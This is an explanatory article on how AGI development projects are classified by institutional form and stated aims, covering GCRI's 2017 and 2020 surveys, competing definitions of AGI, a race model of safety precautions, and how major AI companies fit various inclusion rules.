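# Classifying AGI development projects by organisational form and stated aims

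## What does it mean to class an AGI project by its form and its aims?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains, as a person can. An AGI project is a research and development effort that aims to build such a system, and it may be a whole organisation or one team inside a larger one. People who study these projects often classify them by organisational form, meaning the kind of institution that runs the project, and by stated aim, meaning what the people running it publicly say their AGI is for. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has done the most systematic classification. Seth Baum surveyed the field for GCRI in 2017, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey with a wider search in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*.

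### The word AGI

Definitions of AGI differ, and some set a much higher bar than GCRI's. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind requires only that AI be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares the two wordings. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and deliberately leaves out economic value. The term goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on international security. His definition, which METR's *AGI* reproduces, covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

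The disagreement arises partly because people confuse the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can hold that AGI arrived years ago, while someone who cares about level can hold that it has not arrived. So when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the foundation ARC Prize, on whose test the model had just set a record, could write the same day that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports both statements, along with a newer source of confusion. An executive order of 29 September 2026 instructs American federal agencies to write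 "superintelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", while keeping the old legal definition for the time being. In an American government document of late 2026, the word may therefore mean any AI, although researchers use it for AI that far exceeds human intelligence.

Who is right about Astra matters little for classifying projects, because a laboratory can aim at AGI whether or not somebody has already reached it. Whoever classifies the projects does need to apply one definition to all of them, because companies have a stake in their own definitions. Fletcher and Vu Khan call vendors' definitions political instruments, which draw attention to certain capabilities and lend legitimacy to the vendor's business model.

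### Four basic forms

The usual forms are the for-profit company, the government body, the nonprofit and the academic institution. They can usually be told apart by who owns the organisation, who may receive its surplus (the income left over after costs), and whom its leaders answer to.

| Form | Who owns it | Who may receive the surplus | To whom its leaders answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit company | Shareholders | Shareholders, through dividends or share buybacks | A board that the shareholders elect |
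| Government body | The state | The state | Ministers or senior officials, and above them a legislature or ruling party |
| Nonprofit | Nobody | Nobody; the money goes back into the organisation's purpose | Its own board, and the authorities that police charities |
| Academic institution | The state, or nobody if it is a private nonprofit university | The institution itself | A governing board, sometimes a ministry |

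Despite its name, a nonprofit may sell products, run a large surplus and pay its director very well. It has no owners, and it may not pay out its surplus as profit. Donors get no shares or votes. The board often chooses its own successors, so outsiders have few ways to remove it, although in the United States a state's attorney general can go to court if directors misuse the assets. This arrangement shields the leadership from investors who want a return, and from most other people. Some of the hardest cases to classify involve a nonprofit that owns shares in a company.

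The academic category fits a little awkwardly with the others because "academic" is not a legal form in the way that "company" is. A university is generally a state institution or a nonprofit. It is academic because it teaches, so GCRI's rules class public universities as academic institutions, not as government. The category is worth keeping separate because a professor with a permanent post chooses her own research questions and worries mainly about the colleagues who review her papers and grant applications. A manager in a government laboratory or a company has much less of that freedom, even where the state owns both the laboratory and the university.

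For-profit companies are either private or listed. Founders, employees, investment funds and other companies hold a private company's shares and sell them by private agreement, not on a stock exchange. A listed company's shares trade on an exchange, where anyone with the money can buy them. (Neither "private" here nor "public corporation", GCRI's term for a listed company, indicates whether the state owns the company.) For an outsider, the main practical difference is disclosure. A company listed in the United States must file audited yearly accounts and quarterly reports, and must promptly announce major events. An American private company of the same size can keep nearly all of this to itself, so statements about who controls it may rest on press reports or on what the company chooses to publish.

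A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company, private or listed, whose charter names a public benefit. Delaware, the state in which most large American companies incorporate, added the form to its law in 2013. Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. This duty is hard to enforce. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, and the courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require it to report to the public. By the table's tests of ownership and surplus, a PBC is therefore simply a for-profit company. Its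 directors have more freedom to put the public benefit ahead of profit, but the law does little to make them do so.

### Project, parent, funder and customer

Much confusion about form comes from looking at the wrong organisation. In an invented example, a university sets up the Tern Institute as a separate nonprofit to build machines that reason, and keeps the right to appoint most of its board. A listed chip maker covers two-thirds of the costs in return for an early look at the results. The institute's only paying customer is a defence ministry, which licenses its planning software.

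Tern is a nonprofit in form, though a journalist could with some truth call it a university laboratory, a corporate venture or a military contractor. The university is its parent, the chip maker funds it and the ministry buys its software, and each has different powers over it. The university can replace the director or close the institute. The chip maker can stop paying, which might eventually force the institute to close, but it cannot dismiss anybody. The ministry can put conditions in its contract or buy software elsewhere. Tern's form would stay the same if the ministry doubled its order. If the chip maker hired all the staff and bought the code, the project's form would change, even if the researchers stayed in the same offices, because a company would be running it.

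The same distinctions help with real cases, though these are seldom as neat. DeepMind, a London company, has had a parent since Google bought it in 2014. Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984, and the Texas company Cycorp later carried it on. The project's customers included American defence agencies, for which it worked on subjects such as terrorism analysis. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed Cyc's form as corporate and recorded its military connections under a separate heading.

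A project's aims may differ from its funder's. The European Commission backed the Human Brain Project, a large academic consortium headquartered in Lausanne, partly in the hope that simulating a brain would revive Europe's economy. The project's own stated aims included sparing animals from laboratory testing. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that eight of the nine projects with military connections in 2020 stated intellectual aims, meaning the pursuit of knowledge or of AGI as an achievement in itself. They concluded that the projects and their host institutions, not the militaries, mainly set the goals. The sample is small, and the evidence consists of public statements, which might not mention a military sponsor's influence on the research. Still, the finding is reason enough not to infer a project's aims from its funding.

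### Why anyone sorts projects this way

One practical reason to class projects by form is that the tools governments and others can use on a project depend on the kind of institution that runs it. Universities already have boards that vet research on human subjects, and Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed in 2013 that similar boards should restrict AGI research that is too dangerous. A company has no such board unless it chooses to create one or the law requires it. For companies, Fitzgerald and colleagues point to financial incentives, corporate governance and regulation, and they add that a company's willingness to accept restrictive rules may depend on how much short-term profit its AGI research brings in. When a government runs its own project, the same state is both developer and regulator, so legislative oversight and treaties between states matter more. This reasoning does not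 assume that one form is safer than another. In a study that Baum and colleagues published in 2011, AGI experts disagreed about the relative merits of research in corporations, in open-source communities and in the American military.

Aims matter partly because of the attitudes that may come with them. Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that researchers who pursue AGI for intellectual reasons are more likely to see building it as worthwhile in itself, and so to give little attention to its dangers. Another argument, from the theory of races, concerns the aims of rival projects taken together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked it out in a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

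In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

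Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also loses ε/*n* from the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and no team then gains by lowering its safety further. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), which falls to zero once μ is as large as *en*.

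For example, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80 per cent of the time. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, while five teams still run a 60 per cent risk. In this formula, halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

Lowering enmity between teams reduced the risk in every version of the model that Armstrong and colleagues examined, but adding teams can raise or lower it. In the version where each team knows its own capability but not the others', going from two teams to five at *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1 raises the risk from about 56 to 72 per cent. At μ = 6, where skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, the same change lowers it from about 2 per cent to 0.5. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

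A survey of projects offers rough real-world counterparts to these quantities. The number of projects stands in for *n*, and a comparison of their stated aims gives some idea of *e*, the enmity between teams. The comparison relies on an assumption from Fitzgerald and colleagues, who suggest that projects may prefer their own AGI more strongly when they disagree about goals. A simple count overstates the number of serious competitors, because the largest projects in 2020 had more than a hundred times as many staff as the smallest, some of which were one person's hobby. The model also gives every team the same enmity towards every other. Stated aims are a crude measure of enmity, which depends on how bad one team thinks another's success would be, so two laboratories can both announce that they are working for all humanity while each thinks the other reckless.

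OpenAI's Charter pledges that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. If kept, this pledge would amount to very low enmity, but it covers only projects that meet that description, and the Charter names no outside body to decide which ones do.

The model's equations don't include organisational form, so they apply equally to a team run by a ministry and one run by a start-up. But organisational form may matter a good deal to the consequences of a race. According to EA Forum's *ai race*, a race between national governments, rather than private firms, could increase global instability and make conflict between great powers more likely. That danger would remain even if every competitor took full precautions with its own system.

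## Which organisations count as AGI projects at all?

Before sorting AGI projects by form or aim, researchers have to decide which organisations count. They can go by an organisation's stated goals, its visible research, or what its models can do. In practice they mix these criteria, and a company on one list may be missing from another.

### The rule GCRI used in 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project if it called its work AGI, or if it was doing research to build something that people consider to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Projects that did not use the term could therefore qualify, including attempts to simulate a whole brain on a computer and sufficiently broad cognitive architectures (computer models of how the parts of a mind work together).

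The project also had to be active, but one visible update between 2018 and 2020 was enough, such as a publication, a website change or a blog post. The update did not have to show progress, since the research might be going on in private. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. A survey using this rule today would cover 2024 to 2026 and include laboratories that have since closed. The rule also misses projects that make no public updates. The researchers used archived websites and the projects' own histories to find six projects that were running in 2017 but not publicly visible, and they suggested that about as many might be invisible in 2020.

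The researchers made an exception for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind today's chatbots. They left out projects that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless the project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They did this mainly because there were too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one, and if all had been included, they would have far outnumbered the other projects. Experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI, and the researchers did not try to settle the question.

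The exception matters far more now than it did in 2020. The leading AI companies of 2026 all rely on deep learning, so whether they count as AGI projects under GCRI's rule depends almost entirely on their stated goals and, in effect, only otherwise on whether they are still active.

Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, because it was not focused enough on AGI, although its researchers had worked with DeepMind on the subject. In 2017, members of Google Brain and other Google researchers had published the transformer, the neural-network design on which OpenAI's GPT models are based. Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023. The GCRI researchers applied their rule correctly, since Google Brain did not present itself as an AGI project, but a rule that depends on such claims will miss groups like it.

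### Declared goals and measured abilities

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, wanted to know which safety practices experts thought AGI laboratories should follow. Their paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), defined these laboratories as "organizations that have the stated goal of building AGI". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met this definition. The researchers added Microsoft and Meta because of their similar research, such as training very large models, rather than a stated goal of building AGI.

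The survey's questionnaire gave Microsoft and Meta as examples of AGI laboratories, so their staff could count themselves in that group. Under the strict definition they would have belonged with "other tech company". The 51 experts who replied agreed with nearly all of the 50 proposed practices, but people who worked at AGI laboratories agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. Using the strict definition might have shifted these averages, but the responses were anonymous, so nobody outside the team can tell by how much.

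Schuett and colleagues also noted that most of the practices were not specific to AGI laboratories and might suit any organisation that builds increasingly general systems. This supports classifying projects by the systems they build rather than by their stated aims, because if the danger lies in the model, it matters little whether the developer hopes to build AGI or only to sell a better office assistant.

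A capability test classifies a project by what its model can do, regardless of what its developer says. The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version, which places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, meaning models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A company cannot avoid these duties by declining to talk about AGI. But the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to ability, and a developer who finds a more efficient method can build an equally capable model below the threshold.

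Measuring ability directly has its own difficulties. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that a comparison with "humans" may mean the best person at a task, a person picked at random, or some average of everybody. The AI researcher François Chollet has objected that developers can raise scores by training on large amounts of suitable data, without making a system better at handling what it has not seen before. In 2023, a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed grading systems by both performance and breadth, which avoids a single cut-off but still requires someone to choose the tasks.

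A capability test also misses projects that have not yet produced anything. Of the 72 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues accepted, 53 were in the two smallest size classes, roughly fifteen full-time staff or fewer. Few if any of those could have passed a capability test, so a list based on one would have left out most of the field that GCRI set out to describe.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, lists the projects that Wang, a long-standing AGI researcher, considers representative of the field. To be listed, a project must be clearly oriented to AGI, still very active, and well documented in technical publications. Wang says that many recent projects are missing because they have not published enough. He also treats all large language models as similar enough for ChatGPT to represent them. The companies that dominate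 the industry therefore share one entry, while older research programmes such as Cyc and ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, have one each. AIXI, an uncomputable mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, also has its own entry (its inventor has proposed a modified version that is computable). Because Wang is counting ideas about how to build AGI, his list suits a student who wants to know what approaches exist, but it would mislead anyone who used it to count competitors.

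### Claims that GCRI turned away

Fitzgerald and colleagues kept a separate list of 39 projects that claimed some focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. They found most of these on Crunchbase, a database of companies, or GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some GitHub users had labelled their own projects as AGI, including a program that plays checkers, a tool for handling dates and times, and several chatbots. Some companies, such as the medical technology firm Medsis and the computer-vision firm Sigmind, used the term in their Crunchbase entries but not on their own websites. Three other firms claimed to be applying AGI to new medical treatments, investment and high-performance computing, but none had a working website.

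The researchers suggested two explanations. Some of these projects may have been doing AGI research without publishing any evidence of it. Others may have used the term "AGI" to attract attention, for instance from search engines, in which case the term had become valuable as a brand even for people who were not building AGI.

Either way, a test based purely on declared goals cannot screen out such claims. Admitting all 39 would have lengthened GCRI's list by more than half. GCRI could not simply have ignored Crunchbase and GitHub either, because they also supplied 25 of the 72 projects it accepted. Schuett and colleagues avoided the problem by considering only a handful of well-known companies, whose research was not in doubt.

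A longer list, headed "other notable projects", had 69 entries. Forty were inactive, most of them former university projects, 29 were not working on AGI, and 15 were not doing research and development to build it. Some fell into more than one of these groups. The list included organisations that study how to make advanced AI safe, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. It also included the Tianjic chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose designers said they wanted to stimulate the development of AGI. The researchers did not count the chip as an AGI project because it was hardware that others might use to build AGI.

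Some decisions were close. A co-founder of Covariant, a robotics company, told an interviewer that it was trying to work out how to build general AI for robots, but Fitzgerald and colleagues decided that this was too little information to establish that it was doing AGI research. Automatski, which called itself a "fundamental research" company, listed AGI among the scientific problems it hoped to solve in the millennium, rather than in the decade or the century, and the researchers found no active project. Project Origin, a small program for simulating artificial life, appears on both the list of 39 and the list of 69.

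These oddities do little harm, because GCRI's 2020 figures include neither list and the researchers did not try to make the longer one complete. They also published their reasons for each decision on the longer list, so a reader who disagrees about Covariant can add it and recount.

### Seven companies without an AGI project

The 69 included seven large technology companies where Fitzgerald and colleagues had searched carefully but found no AGI project: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter. The researchers thought this notable given the companies' wealth.

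The evidence differed by company. Alibaba had a research academy with five AI laboratories, all working on narrower subjects such as speech, vision and city management. Intel had written in 2017 that general AI was still a long way off. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but the researchers found no indication that the company was doing so, and they did not count his ambition alone as a project. They found no public evidence of an AGI project at Apple either, but conceded that the company, which had a reputation for secrecy, might be working on one privately.

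Some of the seven have since changed their position. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective in AI, and at its Apsara conference that September he named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba also trains Qwen, a large family of language models, so it would now pass all three tests.

Amazon is a less clear case. In December 2024 it announced the Amazon AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, with the stated purpose of developing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. A surveyor who accepts the lab's name as a declaration of its aims would include it, but one who requires an explicit goal of building AGI would need more evidence, because useful agents need not be generally intelligent.

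Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. In March 2025 his AI company xAI acquired it. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its goal was to build a good AGI. X is therefore part of an AGI project, though the social network is not an AGI project itself.

Since 2025, Salesforce's researchers have promoted the phrase "enterprise general intelligence", meaning AI that performs business tasks capably and consistently. This is a narrower aim than AGI. The 2020 finding on Apple, Intel and Sony is weak evidence about 2026, so anyone updating the survey would have to search all three again.

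### Builders who avoid the word

Other organisations build very general models but dislike the term AGI. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI, and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. Mistral's language models are as general in kind as those of its American competitors, but GCRI's rule would exclude the company because it works on deep learning and does not say it is trying to build AGI.

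Anthropic objects to the term "AGI" more than to the goal. One of its founders, Ben Mann, prefers "transformative AI", and Fletcher and Vu Khan describe his test for it. An AI agent passes for a job if an employer hires it for that job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, so that a job paying twice as much counts twice. This is very close to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which concerns most economically valuable work. A surveyor who searched only for "AGI" would put the two companies in different categories although they are aiming at nearly the same thing.

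Microsoft had contractual reasons to be careful with the term AGI. Its investment agreement with OpenAI would end its right to benefit from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. According to leaked documents, the two companies had defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan argue that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do, even if the technology stays the same.

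Until that revision, the contract also restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. In November 2025, a few weeks after the restriction ended, its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He described this as highly advanced AI that stays under human control and tends to focus on particular fields, such as medicine. A system that exceeds doctors at diagnosis but does little else would be superhuman but narrow, so it is debatable whether Microsoft was in effect declaring that it aims to build AGI.

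In the opposite case, a company has the goal but no model. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. They said its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, but the company had nothing yet that outsiders could test.

The table applies the tests to these four companies, on the basis of their public positions in 2024 and 2025.

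| Company | Declares AGI as its goal, in that word | Declares the same goal in other words | Meets GCRI's 2020 rule | Has released a very general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not usually | Yes | Yes, if "transformative AI" counts as AGI | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Debatable | Yes, because it declares superintelligence | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Yes | Yes | No, at its founding |

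A surveyor who requires companies to use the term "AGI" would probably list none of the four. GCRI's rule includes all but Mistral, and a capability test includes all but Safe Superintelligence. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues, who defined AGI by what it can do, listed Anthropic among companies with the stated goal of building AGI, regardless of which term its founders preferred.

Whether projects are classified by their use of the term "AGI" or by what they aim to build matters more each year, because companies have been changing their vocabulary. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, and in July 2025 he wrote of "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to turn its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence. Both companies were still AGI projects,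 since a system that far exceeds people at most tasks also matches them. Searching for "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" would create a new problem, at least in American government documents, where since September 2026 the word may mean any AI.

### Is AGI too vague to be a goal?

Some researchers think that AGI is too poorly defined for anyone to properly aim at it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. They first argue that people use the term for different goals, so its popularity creates a false impression of agreement. They also argue that a vague goal makes for poor science, because if a paper claims progress towards AGI without defining it, no experiment could show the claim to be false.

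Their other main objection is that defining AGI involves judgments about what is worth doing, although companies often present it as a technical matter. OpenAI's Charter measures intelligence by economic value, and it isn't obvious why that should come before everything else. The word "generality" leaves similar choices unstated. It may mean that a system handles many tasks, that it copes with tasks unlike those it was trained on, or that it takes in many kinds of data. A developer who promises generality can put off saying which kind people need. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals instead of one.

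A better definition of AGI might avoid the problems, and the paper discusses Google DeepMind's scheme of levels as an example of careful work. But it gives three reasons to doubt that a better definition would be enough. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it offers the whole field a single vision, which the paper argues the field should do without. Second, the words "intelligence" and "general" have such a hold on the public that careful definitions would do little to restrain the hype. Third, people who pursue AGI often lose sight of what the technology is for. If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper proposes that it be to support and benefit human beings.

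Wang, who has spent much of his career on AGI, agrees that researchers disagree but draws a milder conclusion. He distinguishes projects that try to reproduce the brain's structure, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, a set of mental functions such as memory and planning, or general principles of rationality. He says the best way to pursue one of these aims is usually a poor way to pursue the others. But he still thinks AGI researchers are recognisably different from mainstream AI researchers because they study intelligence as a whole.

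Vagueness may help explain why so many companies declare AGI as their goal. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI lie so far in the future that nobody can check them now, and that this keeps attention and investment flowing. A technology with vague uses can interest many kinds of investor, and its backers can revise the promise after a disappointment. The makers of insulin could not do this, because everyone knew what insulin was supposed to do. The paper relies on public statements by AGI's promoters, so it gives a plausible account of how the promise attracts money but does not measure how much.

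A survey can still record that an organisation has declared AGI as its goal, just as a census can record people's religion without settling any question of theology. Eddie Wu's statement to investors can be attributed and dated, and it remains a fact about Alibaba even if AGI turns out to be a muddled idea. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are arguing about what researchers ought to pursue, while a survey only needs to record what researchers say they are pursuing. If Belsunces Gonçalves is right that such declarations move money and political attention, there is all the more reason to record them.

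Relying on organisations' own declarations works for recording their aims but less well for counting competitors. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, all the teams compete for the same prize. A group simulating a brain and a company training language models may both declare AGI as their aim without competing in any useful sense, so the 72 projects of 2020 should not be read as 72 teams in one race. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the category was loose, borrowing the researcher Ben Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set". A surveyor can reduce the problem by recording each organisation's own definition of AGI beside its declaration, with the date of both. OpenAI would need more than one entry, because by 2023 it was using a simpler definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", alongside the one in its Charter.

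## How did the first surveys sort projects by type of institution?

Eleven surveys of AGI projects had appeared before 2017, but they mainly compared how the systems worked, how far they had progressed and how promising their approaches looked. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) aimed to record what a policymaker would want to know, such as what kind of institution ran each project and in which country. Earlier surveys had covered noteworthy examples, but Baum tried to list every active project, because someone drafting a law or treaty needs to know all the countries and institutions it would have to cover.

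Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, repeated the survey three years later and found 72 projects in 37 countries. The total rose by 60 per cent, but the field grew by much less, because most of the difference comes from where the researchers looked.

### Where the researchers looked

Baum first looked for projects in what AGI researchers had written about their own and each other's work. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, and two online lists of projects. He also searched Google and Google Scholar by keyword, added projects he already knew about, and followed up references he found.

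Most of these sources are better for finding projects whose members publish research. A professor's project produces papers, but a start-up with four employees may have only a website and an entry in a business database. Baum could find it mainly through a keyword search, or because he had already heard of it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues kept all of Baum's methods and updated his searches of the journal and the conference proceedings. They also searched Crunchbase and GitHub and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. One of those readers, Marek Rosa, ran GoodAI, a Prague company already on the list. The team collected most of its data between June and September 2020, then sent a draft to selected colleagues to ask about projects it had missed.

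Both surveys used only published information, such as papers, project websites and press articles, and the 2020 team searched only in English. A few projects from outside the English-speaking world still appear, including He4o, a Chinese project on GitHub, but a company that described itself only in Chinese or Russian could easily be missing. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore called their total of 72 a lower bound.

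### Turning text into numbers

The researchers recorded seven attributes of each project. For most attributes, they read what the project had published and chose from a short list of categories.

| Attribute | What the researchers recorded in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Type of institution | One or two of six types |
| Open-source code | Free to download, available on request, or not available |
| Military connections | Yes, no or unspecified |
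| Nationality | One lead country, plus any partner countries |
| Stated goals | One or more of six kinds, or unspecified |
| Engagement on safety | Active, moderate, dismissive or unspecified |
| Size | Five classes, from about five full-time staff or fewer to about 50 or more |

The researchers sorted projects using a method social scientists call coding. They took their first categories from earlier writing on AGI and their own knowledge of the subject, then adjusted them as they read about the projects. This helps the categories fit the material, but makes the results depend on the researchers' judgment.

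Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that some of their classifications were matters of opinion, such as whether a group is really working on AGI or whether a collaborator is close enough to count as a partner. Others needed no interpretation, and they gave the example that the University of Southern California is an academic institution in the United States. They warned readers to treat the results as one take on the field, which other researchers might code differently. They published their reasons and evidence for each project, as they did for the longer list of projects they left out.

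The researchers reported coding 46 data points differently from Baum's first survey, and these changes give some idea of how stable the attributes are. In 22 cases the project itself had changed, in 18 the coding rules had changed, and in six the researchers were correcting an error or oversight. Only four of the 46 changes concerned the type of institution, and none of those was a correction. Eight concerned stated goals and ten concerned size.

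Institution type therefore looks like one of the easier attributes to code, probably because companies usually identify themselves as companies. But the evidence is limited, because Baum worked on both surveys and the 2020 team described no test in which two people coded the same projects separately. Without such a test, we don't know how often someone else applying the same rules would reach the same answers.

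### Six types of institution

The 2020 rules divide projects among six types.

| Type | Rule | Example from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | The institution teaches at college or university level | ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Government | The institution is part of a local or national government, and is not a public college or university | China Brain Project, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
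| Nonprofit | The institution has the formal structure of a nonprofit and is not academic | Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, in Tokyo |
| Private corporation | The institution is for-profit and does not issue public stock | Vicarious, in San Francisco |
| Public corporation | The institution is for-profit and issues public stock | Tencent AI Lab |
| None | The project has no formal institution behind it | AGI Brain, an Iranian project |

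(The published rule for academic institutions refers to "secondary education", which normally means schools for teenagers, but its examples are colleges and universities.)

A university could often fit two of these descriptions, in which case the rules class it as academic. Blue Brain, a project to simulate a brain, was academic because it belonged to the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, a Swiss federal institute that teaches students. The China Brain Project counted as governmental because the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state research body, though Fitzgerald and colleagues described the Academy as heavily academic. Two neuroscientists doing similar work on state salaries could thus appear under different types because only one of them worked for a university.

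The "none" category also required judgment. Mohammadreza Alidoust, who founded AGI Brain, was affiliated with a company in Mashhad, Iran. The researchers mentioned the company in their list of projects but did not treat it as the project's institutional home, so they put AGI Brain under "none". If they had, the count of company projects would have been one higher.

Many AGI projects involve several organisations, so the researchers also needed a rule for partners. They could record two types for one project, but they considered a partner only if it had been active within the past three years and the project's website or another key document formally recognised the partnership. Writing papers together was not enough, because so many of the projects were highly collaborative that, they said, counting such looser ties would have made the survey unmanageable.

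This rule greatly affected the classification of ACT-R, a theory of human thinking and a software framework for simulating it. Its website listed 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries, including several American military research organisations. The researchers noticed that the list included people who had since moved on to other work, and they could not confirm any active partner, so they coded ACT-R as purely academic and purely American. With a looser rule, they might have coded it as a joint academic and government project with a presence in 19 countries.

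Baum had used a looser rule in 2017. He coded Animats, a small project that tries to build AGI by starting from the intelligence of animals, as both academic and corporate, because researchers at Swedish and American universities were working with the Swiss company NNAISENSE. In 2020 the team coded it as academic only, although its entry still listed NNAISENSE as a partner. The entry for AGI Laboratory, an American private company, listed Microsoft as a partner but did not add "public corporation" to its type. Having a listed partner was evidently not enough to give a project a second type. The team appears to have coded these projects by the type of institution that led them.

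### The counts for 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 39 projects in private companies, 15 in academic institutions, six in nonprofits, six in listed companies, three in government and seven with no institution. These numbers add up to 76, although there were only 72 projects, because four projects had two types:

- Soar, a cognitive architecture, was academic and private. John Laird led it at the University of Michigan, and a spin-off company, SoarTech, also worked on it.
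- FLOWERS, a French project, was academic and governmental. Its leaders worked at Inria, the national institute for computing research, and at the engineering school ENSTA ParisTech.
- OpenAI was both a nonprofit and a private company.
- SingularityNET, an open platform for AI programs led by Ben Goertzel, was also both a nonprofit and a private company.

Percentages should therefore be calculated out of the 72 projects. Private companies were involved in 54 per cent of them, and private or public companies in 45 projects, or about 63 per cent. Three of the 45, Soar, OpenAI and SingularityNET, also involved other types of institution, which leaves 42 purely corporate projects. The report's summary called OpenAI "a nonprofit based in San Francisco", although the survey data listed it as both a nonprofit and a company.

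Six projects on the list belonged to publicly traded companies: Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab, Microsoft Research AI, Facebook's CommAI, Uber AI Labs and Google's DeepMind. DeepMind has never sold shares to the public, so the researchers evidently went by its parent's status. This is reasonable because a parent's board and shareholders have the final say over a subsidiary it owns outright, but the written rules do not mention subsidiaries. Uber had announced in May 2020, shortly before the team began collecting data, that it was closing its laboratory, but the project stayed on the list because it had been active since 2018.

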